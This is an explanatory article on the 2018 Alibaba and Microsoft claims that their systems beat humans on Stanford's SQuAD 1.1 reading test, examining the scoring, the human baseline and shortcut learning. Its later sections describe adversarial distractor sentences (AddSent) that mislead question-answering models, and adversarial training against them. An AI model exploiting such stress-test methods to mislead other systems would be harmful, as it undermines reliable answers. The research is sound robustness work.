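# Alibaba and Microsoft's 2018 claims that AI beat humans at reading comprehension

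## The Stanford test and the January 2018 announcements

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) contains about 108,000 questions on paragraphs from Wikipedia. Researchers at Stanford University published it in 2016 so that others could train and compare programs for machine reading comprehension, the task of answering questions about a given text. In the same week of January 2018, the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba and the American software company Microsoft announced that their systems had matched or beaten the score Stanford listed for people. News organizations then reported that computers could read better than humans.

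Both systems got the scores their makers reported. Whether those scores supported the headlines depends on what the test required systems to do, how Stanford marked the answers, and how large the leads were.

### A paragraph, a question and a span

In SQuAD 1.1, the version behind the 2018 claims, every question comes with a paragraph, and the answer is always a span, a continuous piece of that paragraph. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, illustrate the format with a paragraph about precipitation, which says that droplets merge when they collide with other raindrops or with ice crystals "within a cloud". A crowdworker, a person paid online for small tasks, wrote the question "Where do water droplets collide with ice crystals to form precipitation?" The correct answer is "within a cloud". A system only has to pick the word where the answer starts and the word where it ends.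 It does not have to compose a sentence, recall a fact or decide whether the paragraph contains an answer.

Selecting a span of text from a passage is a narrower task than the word "reading" suggests, but it isn't trivial. A paragraph of 122 words, about the average for the dataset, contains some 7,500 different spans. Rajpurkar (2017), in *The Stanford Question Answering Dataset*, compares the task to the last step of a web search, when the engine has found the right document and must extract the shortest piece that answers the user's question. The format was also practical because a computer can mark spans automatically, while free-form answers are much harder to mark.

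To build the set, Rajpurkar and colleagues randomly chose 536 of 10,000 prominent English Wikipedia articles, which gave them 23,215 paragraphs. Crowdworkers wrote up to five questions on each paragraph and highlighted the answers. The researchers encouraged them to write the questions in their own words and disabled copying and pasting from the paragraph. They then randomly assigned 80 percent of the articles to training, 10 percent to a development set that teams can use to check their progress, and 10 percent to the final test.

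The test portion has 9,533 questions, which nobody outside Stanford sees. Each team must submit its system to Stanford, which runs it on these questions and posts the result on a public leaderboard. Neither company could therefore train on the test answers, but both submitted several versions over the preceding months and saw each version's score.

Stanford reports two scores. Exact match, or EM, is the percentage of answers identical to one of the reference answers crowdworkers gave to the same question. F1 gives partial credit for words shared with a reference answer. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

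Suppose that the reference answer is "within a cloud" and a system returns "a cloud". Once the articles are gone, the reference has two words, "within cloud", and the system's answer has one, "cloud". The two are not identical, so EM is 0. For F1, one first computes precision, the share of the system's words that appear in the reference, which is 1 out of 1. Recall is the share of the reference's words that the system found, here 1 out of 2. F1 combines them:

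F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 2/3

Anyone who wanted to know where the droplets collide would accept either answer, but EM gives "a cloud" zero, the same score it would give a wrong answer such as "Belgium". When a question has several reference answers, Stanford uses the highest F1 score among them, then averages the scores over all questions. If one crowdworker had highlighted only "a cloud", the system's answer would have earned full marks on both measures.

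### How the two systems chose a span

Alibaba's system was SLQA+, short for Semantic Learning for Question Answering. *Multi-Granularity Hierarchical Attention Fusion Networks for Reading Comprehension and Question Answering* (Wang, Yan and Wu, 2018) describes a neural network that works in three stages.

The network first encodes each word of the question and the paragraph as a vector, a list of numbers. Part of the vector comes from GloVe, a published table with one fixed vector per word, and part comes from ELMo, a language model whose vector for a word varies with the words around it. A recurrent network, which processes text one word at a time, then runs over the sequence in both directions and adds information about the neighboring words to each vector.

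The middle stage is attention, which computes how relevant one word is to another. SLQA+ scores the similarity of every question word to every paragraph word and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. It uses these weights to attach to each paragraph word a blend of the question words most similar to it. In the precipitation example, "collision" in the paragraph should draw heavily on "collide" in the question. SLQA+ then compares the paragraph with itself the same way, so a clue in one sentence can alter the vectors in another. After each comparison, a gate, which is a learned setting between 0 and 1, controls how much of the new information to mix into the old vector.

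To locate the answer, the network compresses the question into a single vector and matches it against the vector of every paragraph word. It does this twice, once for the probability that the answer starts at that word and once for the probability that it ends there. It scores each span from word *s* to word *e* by multiplying the start probability of *s* by the end probability of *e*, and returns the highest-scoring span in which *e* is at most 15 words after *s*. In the Alibaba team's own tests, this last matching of question to paragraph mattered most. Without it, a single network's EM on the development questions fell from 80.0 to 65.4, while removing ELMo lowered EM by only 2.4 points.

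Microsoft's system, r-net+, came from its Beijing laboratory. Microsoft Research Asia's technical report *R-NET* (2017) describes the predecessor. Stanford's leaderboard doesn't link the r-net+ entry to a paper, so it is unclear what r-net+ added. R-NET has the same broad plan as SLQA+. It builds its word vectors from GloVe and from the spelling of each word, which helps with words missing from GloVe. It then goes through the paragraph, attaches the relevant part of the question to each word, and applies a gate that scales down words of little relevance to the question.

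Next, a "self-matching" layer compares each word in the paragraph with the whole paragraph. The Microsoft team added it because a recurrent network retains only limited context in practice, and the evidence for an answer may be several sentences away. The final stage picks the start of the answer first and uses that choice to pick the end, whereas SLQA+ computes the start and end separately.

Both companies got their headline scores from an ensemble, which combines the answers of several networks. Alibaba trained SLQA+ 15 times with the same design and settings and, for each question, took the answer with the highest total confidence across the 15 runs. Microsoft had combined 18 runs of R-NET in the same way in 2017. The best single SLQA+ network of that month reached 80.436 EM and the single r-net+ network 79.901, both about two points below the human figure, so each company needed an ensemble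 to pass it.

### The scores and the margins

The human performance score on SQuAD 1.1 is 82.304 EM and 91.221 F1. Stanford obtained it by marking one crowdworker's answer to each question against the answers of others. The entries on Stanford's leaderboard around the turn of the year compare with it as follows, with the number of exact matches calculated from the EM percentages and the 9,533 questions.

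| Entry | Leaderboard date | EM | F1 | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human performance score | – | 82.304 | 91.221 | 7,846 |
| Microsoft, r-net (ensemble) | December 17, 2017 | 82.136 | 88.126 | 7,830 |
| Microsoft, r-net+ (ensemble) | January 3, 2018 | 82.650 | 88.493 | 7,879 |
| Alibaba, SLQA+ (ensemble) | January 5, 2018 | 82.440 | 88.607 | 7,859 |

Alibaba's system thus beat the human figure by 13 questions and Microsoft's by 33. No one held a press event for Microsoft's previous version, which fell 16 questions short in December.

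These leads are small for a test of this size. If Stanford had drawn a different 9,533 questions of the same kind, every score would have differed somewhat by chance. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of exact matches and n is the number of questions. With p near 0.82, the standard error is about 0.39 percentage points, or 37 questions. Alibaba's lead was 0.136 points and Microsoft's was 0.346, both smaller than one standard error of a single score. The formula probably understates the error because it assumes the questions are independent, and these came in clusters from roughly fifty articles.

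A better calculation would account for the people and the systems having answered the same questions. Call *b* the number of questions on which only the system had an exact match, and *c* the number on which only the human answer did. The lead is *b* − *c*, and if the two were equal in ability, its standard error would be about √(*b* + *c*). Microsoft's lead of 33 questions would reach two standard errors, the conventional threshold, only if *b* + *c* were no more than about 270. The system would then have missed at least about 1,530 of the 1,687 questions on which the human answer was not an exact match. That much overlap is hard to believe, but ruling it out would require results for each question, and the leaderboard gives only totals.

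On F1, people were still ahead, by 2.6 points over Alibaba and 2.7 over Microsoft, a far larger gap than either company's lead on EM. Because an exact match always has an F1 of 1, one can use the two scores to calculate the average F1 of the remaining answers. It was about 50 percent for the human answers, 35 percent for SLQA+ and 34 percent for r-net+. When people failed to match a reference answer exactly, they tended to come closer to it than the systems did.

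### The announcements and the headlines

Alibaba made the stronger claim. *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, published on the company's news site, Alizila, quoted Luo Si, chief scientist for natural language processing at Alibaba's research institute, on the "milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension". The article specifies that the lead was on exact match but omits F1, on which Alibaba's system trailed humans.

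Microsoft's blog post claimed a tie with humans, announcing an AI that could "read a document and answer questions about it as well as a person". It called this a "human parity milestone" and described Alibaba's score as "also about the same as a human". *For Some Definition of "Read" and "Answer"* (Durusau, 2018) quotes the post at length and then criticizes it. Given the margins, parity was a fair description of the EM scores, but "a document" overstated the length of the text, which was one paragraph of an encyclopedia.

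Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, was more careful. *AI can read! Tech firms race to smarten up thinking machines* (Associated Press, 2018) quoted a LinkedIn post in which he praised the team but added that "we are still a long way" from computers that comprehend general text as humans do. The AP reporter wrote of an "estimated human score", a qualification that most of the coverage lacked.

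CNN's headline, as the local television station WTKR ran it, was *Computers are getting better than humans at reading* (2018), which presented one result as a general trend. The story quoted Alibaba's statement that this was the "first time that a machine has outperformed humans on such a test". Bloomberg's report appeared in Fortune as *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018). The Next Web quoted Newsweek's headline as "AI can read better than humans". None of these headlines mentions Stanford, Wikipedia or a test, and all of them follow Alibaba's "surpass" rather than Microsoft's "as well as".

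The coverage also spread a factual error. Fortune reported that Alibaba had asked its system for exact answers to more than 100,000 questions, and Lee (2018) repeated this in the Mercury News article *Microsoft, Alibaba AI programs beat humans in a Stanford reading test*. That was the size of the whole dataset, but the scored test had only 9,533 questions. The companies had trained their systems on most of the rest, with the answers supplied. The mistake makes the result look more certain than it was. With 100,000 test questions, the standard error would have been about 0.12 points, and Microsoft's lead would have been almost three standard errors instead of less than one.

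In the statement that Fortune printed, Luo Si said machines could now answer questions such as "what causes rain" with high accuracy. The nearest question in Stanford's published sample is "What causes precipitation to fall?" The expected answer is "gravity", and the accompanying paragraph contains the words "falls under gravity".

### Who was first

The sources give two sets of dates. Stanford's leaderboard lists r-net+ under January 3 and SLQA+ under January 5. In the passage Durusau quotes, Microsoft's post gives these as the submission dates. Alizila dates Alibaba's score to January 11, and the CNN story on WTKR reported that Microsoft passed the human score "a day later". Bloomberg attributed that order to Alibaba, which said Microsoft's results "were finalized" a day after its own.

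The most likely explanation is that the leaderboard shows submission dates, while January 11 and 12 are the days the official results came out. If so, Microsoft submitted first but Alibaba got its result first, and each company could call itself the winner. The evidence that Alibaba got its result first is weaker, because every report that names a source for it cites Alibaba.

Alibaba's researchers were inconsistent. Wang and colleagues claim first place on the leaderboard as of January 12, but only to be "among the first" to surpass the human EM score. Their results table shows Microsoft's r-net+ ahead on EM, 82.6 to 82.4, and Alibaba's SLQA+ ahead on F1, 88.6 to 88.5. eWeek's *Microsoft's AI Sets New Machine Reading Comprehension Record* ranked Microsoft first based on EM. Lee credited Alibaba instead and misprinted Microsoft's score as 82.605.

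In the 2019 Microsoft Research post *Bringing the power of machine reading comprehension to specialized documents*, T. J. Hazen still described R-NET as the first system to reach parity with people on SQuAD. By then, being first mattered much less, because a joint laboratory of HIT and the Chinese company iFLYTEK had passed the human EM score with an entry dated January 22, 2018, and many others had followed.

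### The claim as an argument

The order of finish has no bearing on whether machines had come to read better than people. That conclusion rests on an argument which the headlines left unstated:

1. The systems outscored the human performance score on SQuAD 1.1.
2. That score shows how well people do on the test.
3. The test measures reading comprehension.

Therefore, machines read better than people.

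The leaderboard is relevant only to the first premise, which is true for EM and false for F1. The second premise is about the crowdworkers and how Stanford used their answers, and the third is about the questions. If either of these is wrong, the conclusion does not follow, however large the lead on the leaderboard. Microsoft's more modest claim, that its system answers questions about a document as well as a person does, also depends on the second and third premises.

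## What the human performance score measured

The argument's second premise is that Stanford's human performance score measures how well people do on the test. Stanford based the score on the crowdworkers' existing reference answers and did not recruit a separate group of readers.

### One worker against the others

Every question came with the answer its writer had highlighted. For the development and test questions, Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least two more answers from other crowdworkers, partly "to get an indication of human performance" and partly to make the scoring of systems more robust. Each worker saw an article's paragraphs and the questions about them, and had to select the shortest span of text that answered each question. If no span did, the worker submitted the question without an answer. The researchers recommended a pace of five questions in two minutes and paid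 $9 an hour.

"SQuAD: 100,000+ Questions for Machine Comprehension of Text" calculated the human score by treating the second answer listed for each question as the human's and marking it against the other answers. The first answer is presumably the question writer's. Below, "the stand-in" means the worker who gave the second answer.

*Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, calculates that these terms meant a suggested time of 24 seconds and pay of six cents per answer. The pace was less harsh than it sounds because workers usually answered several questions about the same paragraph. An adult needs about half a minute to read 122 words, which leaves about 18 seconds to find and highlight each of five answers. That is plenty of time to find a date, but not much to compare possible spans.

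Yoav Goldberg, a natural language processing specialist at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, made a similar point in a January 2018 article by James Vincent of The Verge (reproduced on downes.ca). Given the workers' pay and the time pressure, Goldberg said, "maybe they weren't really doing their best". Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, also suspect that low pay hurt the workers' scores. They contrast such baselines with the chess match in which IBM's Deep Blue faced Garry Kasparov, one of the best players in the world. The suspicion is reasonable, but none of them measured the effect. Stanford's marking method is a stronger reason to distrust the human score, because arithmetic can show the bias.

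### The extra reference answer

A system could match any reference answer on the list. The list included the answer from the person who represented human performance, so Stanford had to remove that answer before marking it. Systems could therefore match one more reference answer than the human could.

Full Fact gives the example of the question "Where has the official home of the Scottish Parliament been since 2004?" Two workers highlighted "Scottish Parliament Building" and one highlighted "Edinburgh". Both answers are defensible, since the paragraph places the building in the Holyrood area of Edinburgh. A system gets full marks for either. But if the worker who highlighted "Edinburgh" is the stand-in, the only references left are two copies of "Scottish Parliament Building", and "Edinburgh" scores zero on both EM and F1.

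Full Fact was probably wrong to report that the answer "Edinburgh" had lowered the human score. SQuAD's *Scottish Parliament* page lists the workers' answers, and "Edinburgh" comes third. If the page keeps Stanford's order, the worker whose answer stood in for human performance was one of the two who chose the building and got full marks. The Scottish Parliament article is also in the development set, so it had no effect on the test set score of 82.304 that Alibaba and Microsoft beat.

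The same page does contain questions on which the stand-in lost marks. The scores below follow from Stanford's rules.

| Question, shortened | Question writer | Stand-in | Third worker | Stand-in's EM | Stand-in's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many seats must a party have to join the Parliamentary Bureau? | five | five or more | five or more seats | 0 | 0.86 |
| How much of the electorate had to vote for the assembly? | majority | 40% | at least 40% | 0 | 0.50 |
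| Where were interviews held? | courtyard | courtyard adjoining the Assembly Hall | the courtyard | 0 | 0.40 |
| Who sets the work agenda? | the Parliamentary Bureau | Presiding Officer | the Parliamentary Bureau | 0 | 0 |

A system that gave the stand-in's answer to any of these questions would have scored 1 on both measures. That includes the wrong answer in the last row, which Stanford kept as a reference answer. The stand-in had misread the paragraph, in which the Presiding Officer convenes the Bureau and the Bureau sets the agenda.

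A program that copied the stand-in's answer to all 9,533 test questions would have scored an EM of 100, while the stand-in scored 82.304 with the same answers.

Even a small effect would have been enough to decide the result in January 2018. The stand-in's answer could help a system only where no other worker had given it, which was the case on the 1,687 test questions that the stand-ins missed. If Microsoft's r-net+ gave the stand-in's answer on 33 of these, or 2 percent, its entire lead came from the extra reference. For Alibaba's SLQA+, the number is 13, less than 1 percent. Only Stanford could count the actual cases, but the real numbers are probably higher, since a system could easily give the same answer as a stand-in, such as "Five or more" to the question about seats.

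The bias is easy to remove. *QuAC* (2018), which introduced another question-answering dataset, leaves out each reference answer in turn, scores the system against the rest and averages the results, so that people and systems are scored against the same number of references. Under that rule, a system that answered "Edinburgh" would get two-thirds of a mark instead of a full one.

### The choice of stand-in

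Stanford's decision to use the second answer was arbitrary, and it could have made a large difference. On the first 71 questions on the Scottish Parliament page, for example, the second answer matches at least one of the other two 64 times, an EM of 90. Using the question writer's answer instead would have given 60 matches, an EM of 85, and using the third worker's would have given 51, an EM of 72. The third worker often highlighted more than the others, such as "a secret ballot" where they chose "secret", and "the main hall" where they chose "main".

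These three people read the same paragraphs, yet their scores are 18 points apart. Such differences partly cancel out over a whole test, but the 1.1 test has only 46 articles, and each worker was asked to answer the questions for an entire article. The human score therefore probably depends on the habits of a few dozen people at most. If personal habit typically moved a stand-in's EM by 5 points from one article to the next, the average over 46 articles would still vary by about 5/√46, or 0.7 points, which is twice Microsoft's lead.

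*FQuAD* (2020), which introduced a French dataset modeled on Stanford's, avoided the problem by treating each of three answers in turn as the human's and averaging the three scores. This makes the human score depend less on one person, but it does not by itself remove the extra reference answer that systems are scored against.

### Extra words and wrong answers

The Verge's article criticized the headlines but misread the exact match (EM) score, telling readers that people get "around 82.3 percent of questions right". The workers whose answers represented human performance chose the same words as another worker on 82.3 percent of the questions, and many of their other answers were also right. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that most mismatches came from including or leaving out unimportant phrases, as with "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough", and few from real disagreement.

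The Scottish Parliament questions fit this description. Six of the stand-in's seven mismatches are differences in how many words to highlight, and only "Presiding Officer" is a wrong answer. The human F1 scores that Rajpurkar and colleagues report for different kinds of answer also fit the description. On the development questions, people scored 95.4 when the answer was a person and 93.9 when it was a date, but 84.5 when it was a clause and 82.4 when it was a verb phrase. It is usually obvious where a name begins and ends, but two careful readers can easily choose different endings for a clause.

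Some questions had no single right answer. The Stanford researchers checked 192 development questions by hand and classed 6.1 percent as ambiguous, because they disagreed with the crowdworker's answer or the question had more than one answer. For 2.6 percent of the development and test questions, at least one of the additional workers marked the question as unanswerable.

Systems could better guess where a crowdworker would end an answer. They had trained on 87,599 questions with the answers highlighted, enough to learn the usual length of an answer to "where" or "how many", while the people had an instruction to pick the shortest span. EM scores therefore partly reflect familiarity with how crowdworkers highlight text, which has little to do with understanding the paragraph.

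Percy Liang, one of the Stanford researchers behind the dataset, told The Verge that even elementary school reading exercises are harder than SQuAD. If so, strict marking and hurried work are much better explanations than poor reading for why adults fail almost one question in five.

### Why there are two human figures

Stanford has published two pairs of human scores for the test set. In the 2016 paper, Rajpurkar and colleagues reported 77.0 EM and 86.8 F1 on version 1.0 of the dataset. For version 1.1, Stanford's leaderboard lists 82.304 EM and 91.221 F1, attributed to the same paper.

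Neither the paper nor the leaderboard explains the rise. In April 2017, Rajpurkar described the same method and gave the higher scores without comment. Additional reference answers would have raised the score by giving the stand-in more chances of a match, and correcting faulty answers would have raised it too, but this is conjecture. The new version does not seem to have been easier in general, since Rajpurkar and colleagues noted that a neural network by Shuohang Wang and Jing Jiang performed about the same on both versions.

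The human score was unstable even within version 1.0. It was 80.3 EM on the development questions and 77.0 on the test questions, although Stanford had divided the articles between the two sets at random. Stanford's own simple model scored nearly the same on both, 40.0 and 40.4. The human scores most likely differed because different workers happened to answer the two sets of questions.

The human score rose from 77.0 to 82.304, an increase about 15 times Microsoft's lead over the higher score. If Stanford had kept the score at 77.0, Microsoft's December 2017 system, which fell just short of 82.304, would have beaten it by five points.

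### What Stanford meant by "human performance"

Goldberg's main objection was that the companies and the press had misunderstood the figure's purpose. He told The Verge that Stanford had collected the human answers "to assess the quality of the dataset, not the humans' abilities". A question is clear if several people highlight the same words in the paragraph, and if they don't, either the question is vague or the workers were careless. On this view, 82.3 measures how much people's answers agree, so a system that exceeds it has not outperformed them.

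That is a good description of what Stanford calculated. Rajpurkar and colleagues wrote that their human score was "based on interannotator agreement", the usual term for how consistently people who label the same data give the same labels. But it only partly describes what Stanford intended. The researchers gave two reasons for collecting the additional answers, and one was to get an indication of human performance. They also used the score as a target. In the abstract of the 2016 paper, they cite the gap between their own model's F1 of 51.0 and the human 86.8 as evidence that the dataset was a good challenge for future research.

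Stanford then put "Human Performance" at the top of a public leaderboard, above a ranking of machines. The Verge blamed the media and public relations for reading too much into the test, but Stanford had set up the comparison they reported.

In January 2018, Rajpurkar told The Verge that before SQuAD, nobody could have said definitively whether computers would ever answer "Wikipedia factoid questions as well as humans". His claim was far narrower than the headlines, but it still assumed that the human score shows how well people answer such questions.

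Later that year, the Stanford researchers Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) conceded in *Know What You Don't Know*, the paper that introduced SQuAD 2.0, that the 2016 evaluation "likely underestimate[s] human accuracy" because it used a single person's answers. For the new version, they took a majority vote among several workers. They Explained the problem in terms of careless or unlucky individual answers and did not mention the extra reference answer that systems had. Declerck and colleagues reached the same conclusion five years later, because Stanford had marked an arbitrary worker against the others.

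The concession did not change the human scores on the version 1.1 leaderboard. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang still wrote in the introduction to the same 2018 paper that recent systems had surpassed "human-level exact match accuracy".

Other researchers kept using the figure, sometimes misunderstanding where it came from. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) charts systems overtaking a human F1 of 91.22. According to the accompanying text, Stanford had a group of people read Wikipedia articles and answer multiple-choice questions, then gave the models the same task. SQuAD had no multiple-choice questions. If it had, two people who understood a paragraph equally well would have chosen the same option, and most of the mismatches that lowered the human score could not have occurred.

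## Whether a high score showed comprehension

The argument's third premise is that SQuAD 1.1 measures reading comprehension. This is a claim about what specialists in testing call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its users take it to measure. A pupil who correctly answers questions about a story has probably understood it, but that inference fails if there is an easier way to get the answers. A shortcut is a superficial pattern that gives right answers without that understanding. By January 2018, researchers had good evidence that SQuAD allowed shortcuts and that systems used them.

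### How the format left room for shortcuts

The answer in SQuAD 1.1 is always in the paragraph, so a system only has to find the best candidate, and a poor candidate will do if the others are worse. Stephen Merity, a language researcher at the software company Salesforce, made this point in a January 2018 report in the Valley News, an American newspaper. He said the model could not signal that a paragraph was insufficient: "It'll always spit you back something."

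*A Talker Ensemble* (2018), a paper on a chatbot from the University of Wrocław, reports that FastQA, a question-answering network trained on SQuAD, often gave nonsense answers when the text was off-topic. The Wrocław team retrained it with extra Wikipedia paragraphs, most of which lacked the answer, and gave it a way to decline to answer. It then rejected 87 percent of the unsuitable paragraphs, but its F1 on SQuAD's development questions fell to 58, and the team dropped the feature. Training on SQuAD 1.1 had not taught the network to recognize a missing answer, and the test did not check for that skill until Rajpurkar and colleagues added unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0.

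The crowdworkers also wrote their questions with the paragraph in front of them, and had about four minutes to write five questions. Despite the instruction to use their own words, one asked "Who went to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak?" about the sentence "Students thronged to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak." A reader who had never heard of Luther or Wittenberg could answer that. People who ask a question to learn something haven't seen the answer, so they can't borrow its wording.

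Most questions were harder to match to the text than this one. Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 192 development questions by hand and found that every one differed somewhat from the text in vocabulary or grammar. In a third of them, the main link to the text was a synonym. A simple program that chose answers by counting the words and word pairs a sentence shared with the question reached an F1 of only 20. But only 13.6 percent of the sample required a reader to connect several sentences, even counting cases where the connection was just a pronoun. For the rest, finding the right sentence was a large part of answering the question.

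The Stanford researchers also noticed that their own statistical model did worse as the grammar of the question diverged from that of the answer sentence, while people did not. That model was much weaker than the later neural networks.

### Answer types and nearby keywords

*Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe, 2017) described a shortcut for answering many SQuAD questions by choosing a phrase of the right type near important words from the question. Its example is "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" The accompanying paragraph says that building went on in numerous palaces and churches, then lists some of the best examples with their dates. A program can find the answer, "1688-1692", by looking for a date beside "St. Kazimierz Church", without connecting the list to the earlier statement as a person would.

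They designed FastQA, the network that the Wrocław team later used, with this shortcut in mind. FastQA receives a signal for whether each paragraph word also appears in the question, and it omits the elaborate word-by-word attention of systems like Microsoft's R-NET. Adding a yes-or-no version of that signal to a basic recurrent network raised its F1 on the development questions from 58.2 to 71.8. On the test questions, FastQA reached 68.4 EM in December 2016, when Microsoft's best single network had 69.5.

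Weissenborn and two colleagues then examined a sample of FastQA's answers. The shortcut would have produced 44 of the 50 correct answers, and it explained 35 of the 55 errors. The errors are better evidence that FastQA used the shortcut, because a correct answer could have come from either the shortcut or real comprehension. On a question about the record low temperature in Fresno, for example, FastQA chose the date of the record high, which appears in the paragraph immediately before the words "while the official record low".

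Weissenborn and colleagues believed that other systems mostly learned the same shortcut. Their evidence for this is weaker, because they read only FastQA's answers and inferred how the other systems worked from their similar scores. By January 2018 the best single network was 12 EM points ahead of FastQA, and some of that gain may have come from something better than keyword matching. But the test's creators still described the leading systems in much the same way. Rajpurkar told The Verge that many of them "use pattern matching to arrive at an answer". Liang said that if the question is when someone was born, the algorithm will detect the "when" and search for dates.

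One of Microsoft's errors fits this description. The Associated Press article *AI can read! Tech firms race to smarten up thinking machines* reported that the company's system, asked which Carolina Panthers player made the most interceptions in the 2015 season, chose Josh Norman, who had four, over Kurt Coleman, who had seven. Both are players listed with a number of interceptions, so answer type and keywords don't distinguish them. Answering correctly requires taking account of "most" and comparing the numbers. Jianfeng Gao of Microsoft's AI research division called this "very simple reasoning" that the machine could not do.

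This was only one error. Microsoft's system missed an exact match on 1,654 test questions, and people make careless mistakes too, like the worker who confused the Presiding Officer with the Parliamentary Bureau. To test whether systems depended on shortcuts, researchers had to make the shortcuts fail on purpose and see how often the answers changed.

### Sentences that almost answer the question

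Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, did this half a year before the announcements. Their method is an adversarial evaluation, which tests a system on inputs that someone has altered to expose its errors while people can still answer them. Their main procedure, AddSent, adds one sentence to the end of the paragraph. The sentence resembles an answer to the question but actually answers a different one. AddSent builds it in four steps:

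1. It changes the question by replacing nouns and adjectives with opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. It picks a fake answer from a fixed list that covers 26 types of answer. Here the fake answer is "Central Park".
3. It combines the two with about 50 grammatical rules: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
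4. Five crowdworkers separately correct the English, and three others discard any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the right answer.

AddSent then tries the surviving versions on the system and keeps the one that leads to the worst answer.

In the best-known example, the paragraph describes John Elway winning Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question is which quarterback was 38 in that game. An ensemble called BiDAF correctly answered "John Elway". Jia and Liang then added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." It has the wrong number and the wrong game, and it doesn't mention anyone's age, but BiDAF changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

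Jia and Liang tested sixteen published systems on 1,000 development questions after adding irrelevant sentences to the paragraphs. With their AddSent method, the systems' average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4, and people's fell from 92.6 to 79.5. Most of the human drop came from the scoring rather than from confusing sentences, because AddSent keeps the worst result from up to five versions of a paragraph, which gives a person more chances to make a mistake. When Jia and Liang instead added one approved sentence at random, a variant called AddOneSent, people scored 89.2 and the systems averaged 46.6. A single irrelevant sentence therefore lowered people's scores by about 3 points and the systems' by about 29.

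Jia and Liang examined questions that four systems had answered correctly before the change. In 96.6 percent of the new errors, the system took its answer from the added sentence. For people, the figure was 27.3 percent. BiDAF was more likely to keep its correct answer when the question shared a run of four words with the original paragraph, presumably because the true sentence then matched the question better than the added one did.

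The systems were trained on ordinary Wikipedia paragraphs, not odd ones that mention "Champ Bowl XXXIV", but the crowdworkers had no practice with such paragraphs either, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't excuse the systems' failures. Jia and Liang also checked 100 of BiDAF's failures by hand and found only one in which the added sentence could count as answering the question.

### Alibaba's own results

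Neither Alibaba's SLQA+ nor Microsoft's r-net+ was among the sixteen systems, but Wang and colleagues at Alibaba ran the test themselves and report the results in the paper in which they claim first place on the leaderboard. The table gives F1 scores. SLQA+'s score on ordinary questions is for the whole development set, while the other two rows use the sample of 1,000.

| | Ordinary questions | AddSent | AddOneSent |
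|---|---|---|---|
| People, majority of three | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 |
| Average of sixteen systems | 75.4 | 36.4 | 46.6 |
| Alibaba, SLQA+ (ensemble) | 88.4 | 54.8 | 64.2 |

Wang and colleagues present these scores as a strength, and SLQA+ outscored every other system in their comparison. The next best, FusionNet, scored 51.4 on AddSent. But SLQA+ was about 4 points behind people on ordinary questions and 25 points behind when each paragraph contained one distracting sentence. The paper lists no score on the distractor tests for Microsoft's r-net+, so that system's resistance to distractors is unknown.

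### Training on distractors

The systems had not been trained on such sentences, so Jia and Liang tested whether one could learn to ignore them. They retrained a single BiDAF network with distractors in the training paragraphs, and its F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the distractor to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, its F1 fell to 39.2. The network had apparently learned another shortcut, which was to disregard the last sentence and avoid answers like "Jeff Dean".

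Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, blamed the lack of variety. They put each distractor at a random place in the paragraph and drew the fake answers from the thousands of real answers in SQuAD's training set. The network they used was the third-best single model on the leaderboard on January 10, 2018. With ordinary training, it scored 84.7 F1 on SQuAD's development questions and 42.5 on AddSent. When a fifth of the training data had varied distractors, it scored 77.0 on AddSent and between 76.0 and 77.5 when they moved the distractors or changed the fake answers.

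The weakness Jia and Liang found was therefore not a fixed limit of neural networks. Wang and Bansal trace it to SQuAD itself, where the answer is usually in a sentence that resembles the question. A network that relies on this resemblance is rarely wrong in training, so training does not require it to learn anything else.

This supports the networks but undermines the third premise. Wang and Bansal's two versions of one network scored 34.5 points apart on AddSent but only 1.2 points apart on SQuAD, and the version that did worse on AddSent scored higher on SQuAD. Someone who saw only the leaderboard would have picked the wrong version as the better reader.

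Later systems also had this weakness. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) tried a different method on BERT, a network that Google had already trained on large amounts of text. The method makes small changes to the network's word vectors during training. It improved ordinary scores but gave little extra protection against AddSent. *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (2021) reported that a similar method raised F1 by about 5 percent for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT.

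In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) tested ELECTRA-base, a network from 2020, which scored an EM of 85.5 on SQuAD and 68.9 on AddSent. After they added AddSent examples to its training data, it scored 90.0 and 88.4. Those last two scores are probably too high, because they may have trained and tested the network on some of the same questions. AddSent consists of altered questions from SQuAD's development set, and one of their runs used 10,570 ordinary training examples, exactly the size of that set.

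ELECTRA-base has 110 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and is tiny compared with the leading language models of 2026. Its errors are no guide to how those models handle distracting text. Jia and Liang's 2017 results are even less useful for that purpose, but they are evidence about the generation of systems that the 2018 headlines described.

### Shortcuts and annotation artifacts

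Keyword matching is different from exploiting annotation artifacts, which are patterns left in a dataset by the way its writers worked, though critics sometimes confuse the two. A system that matches keywords needs both the question and the paragraph, while one that exploits an artifact can guess answers from only one of them.

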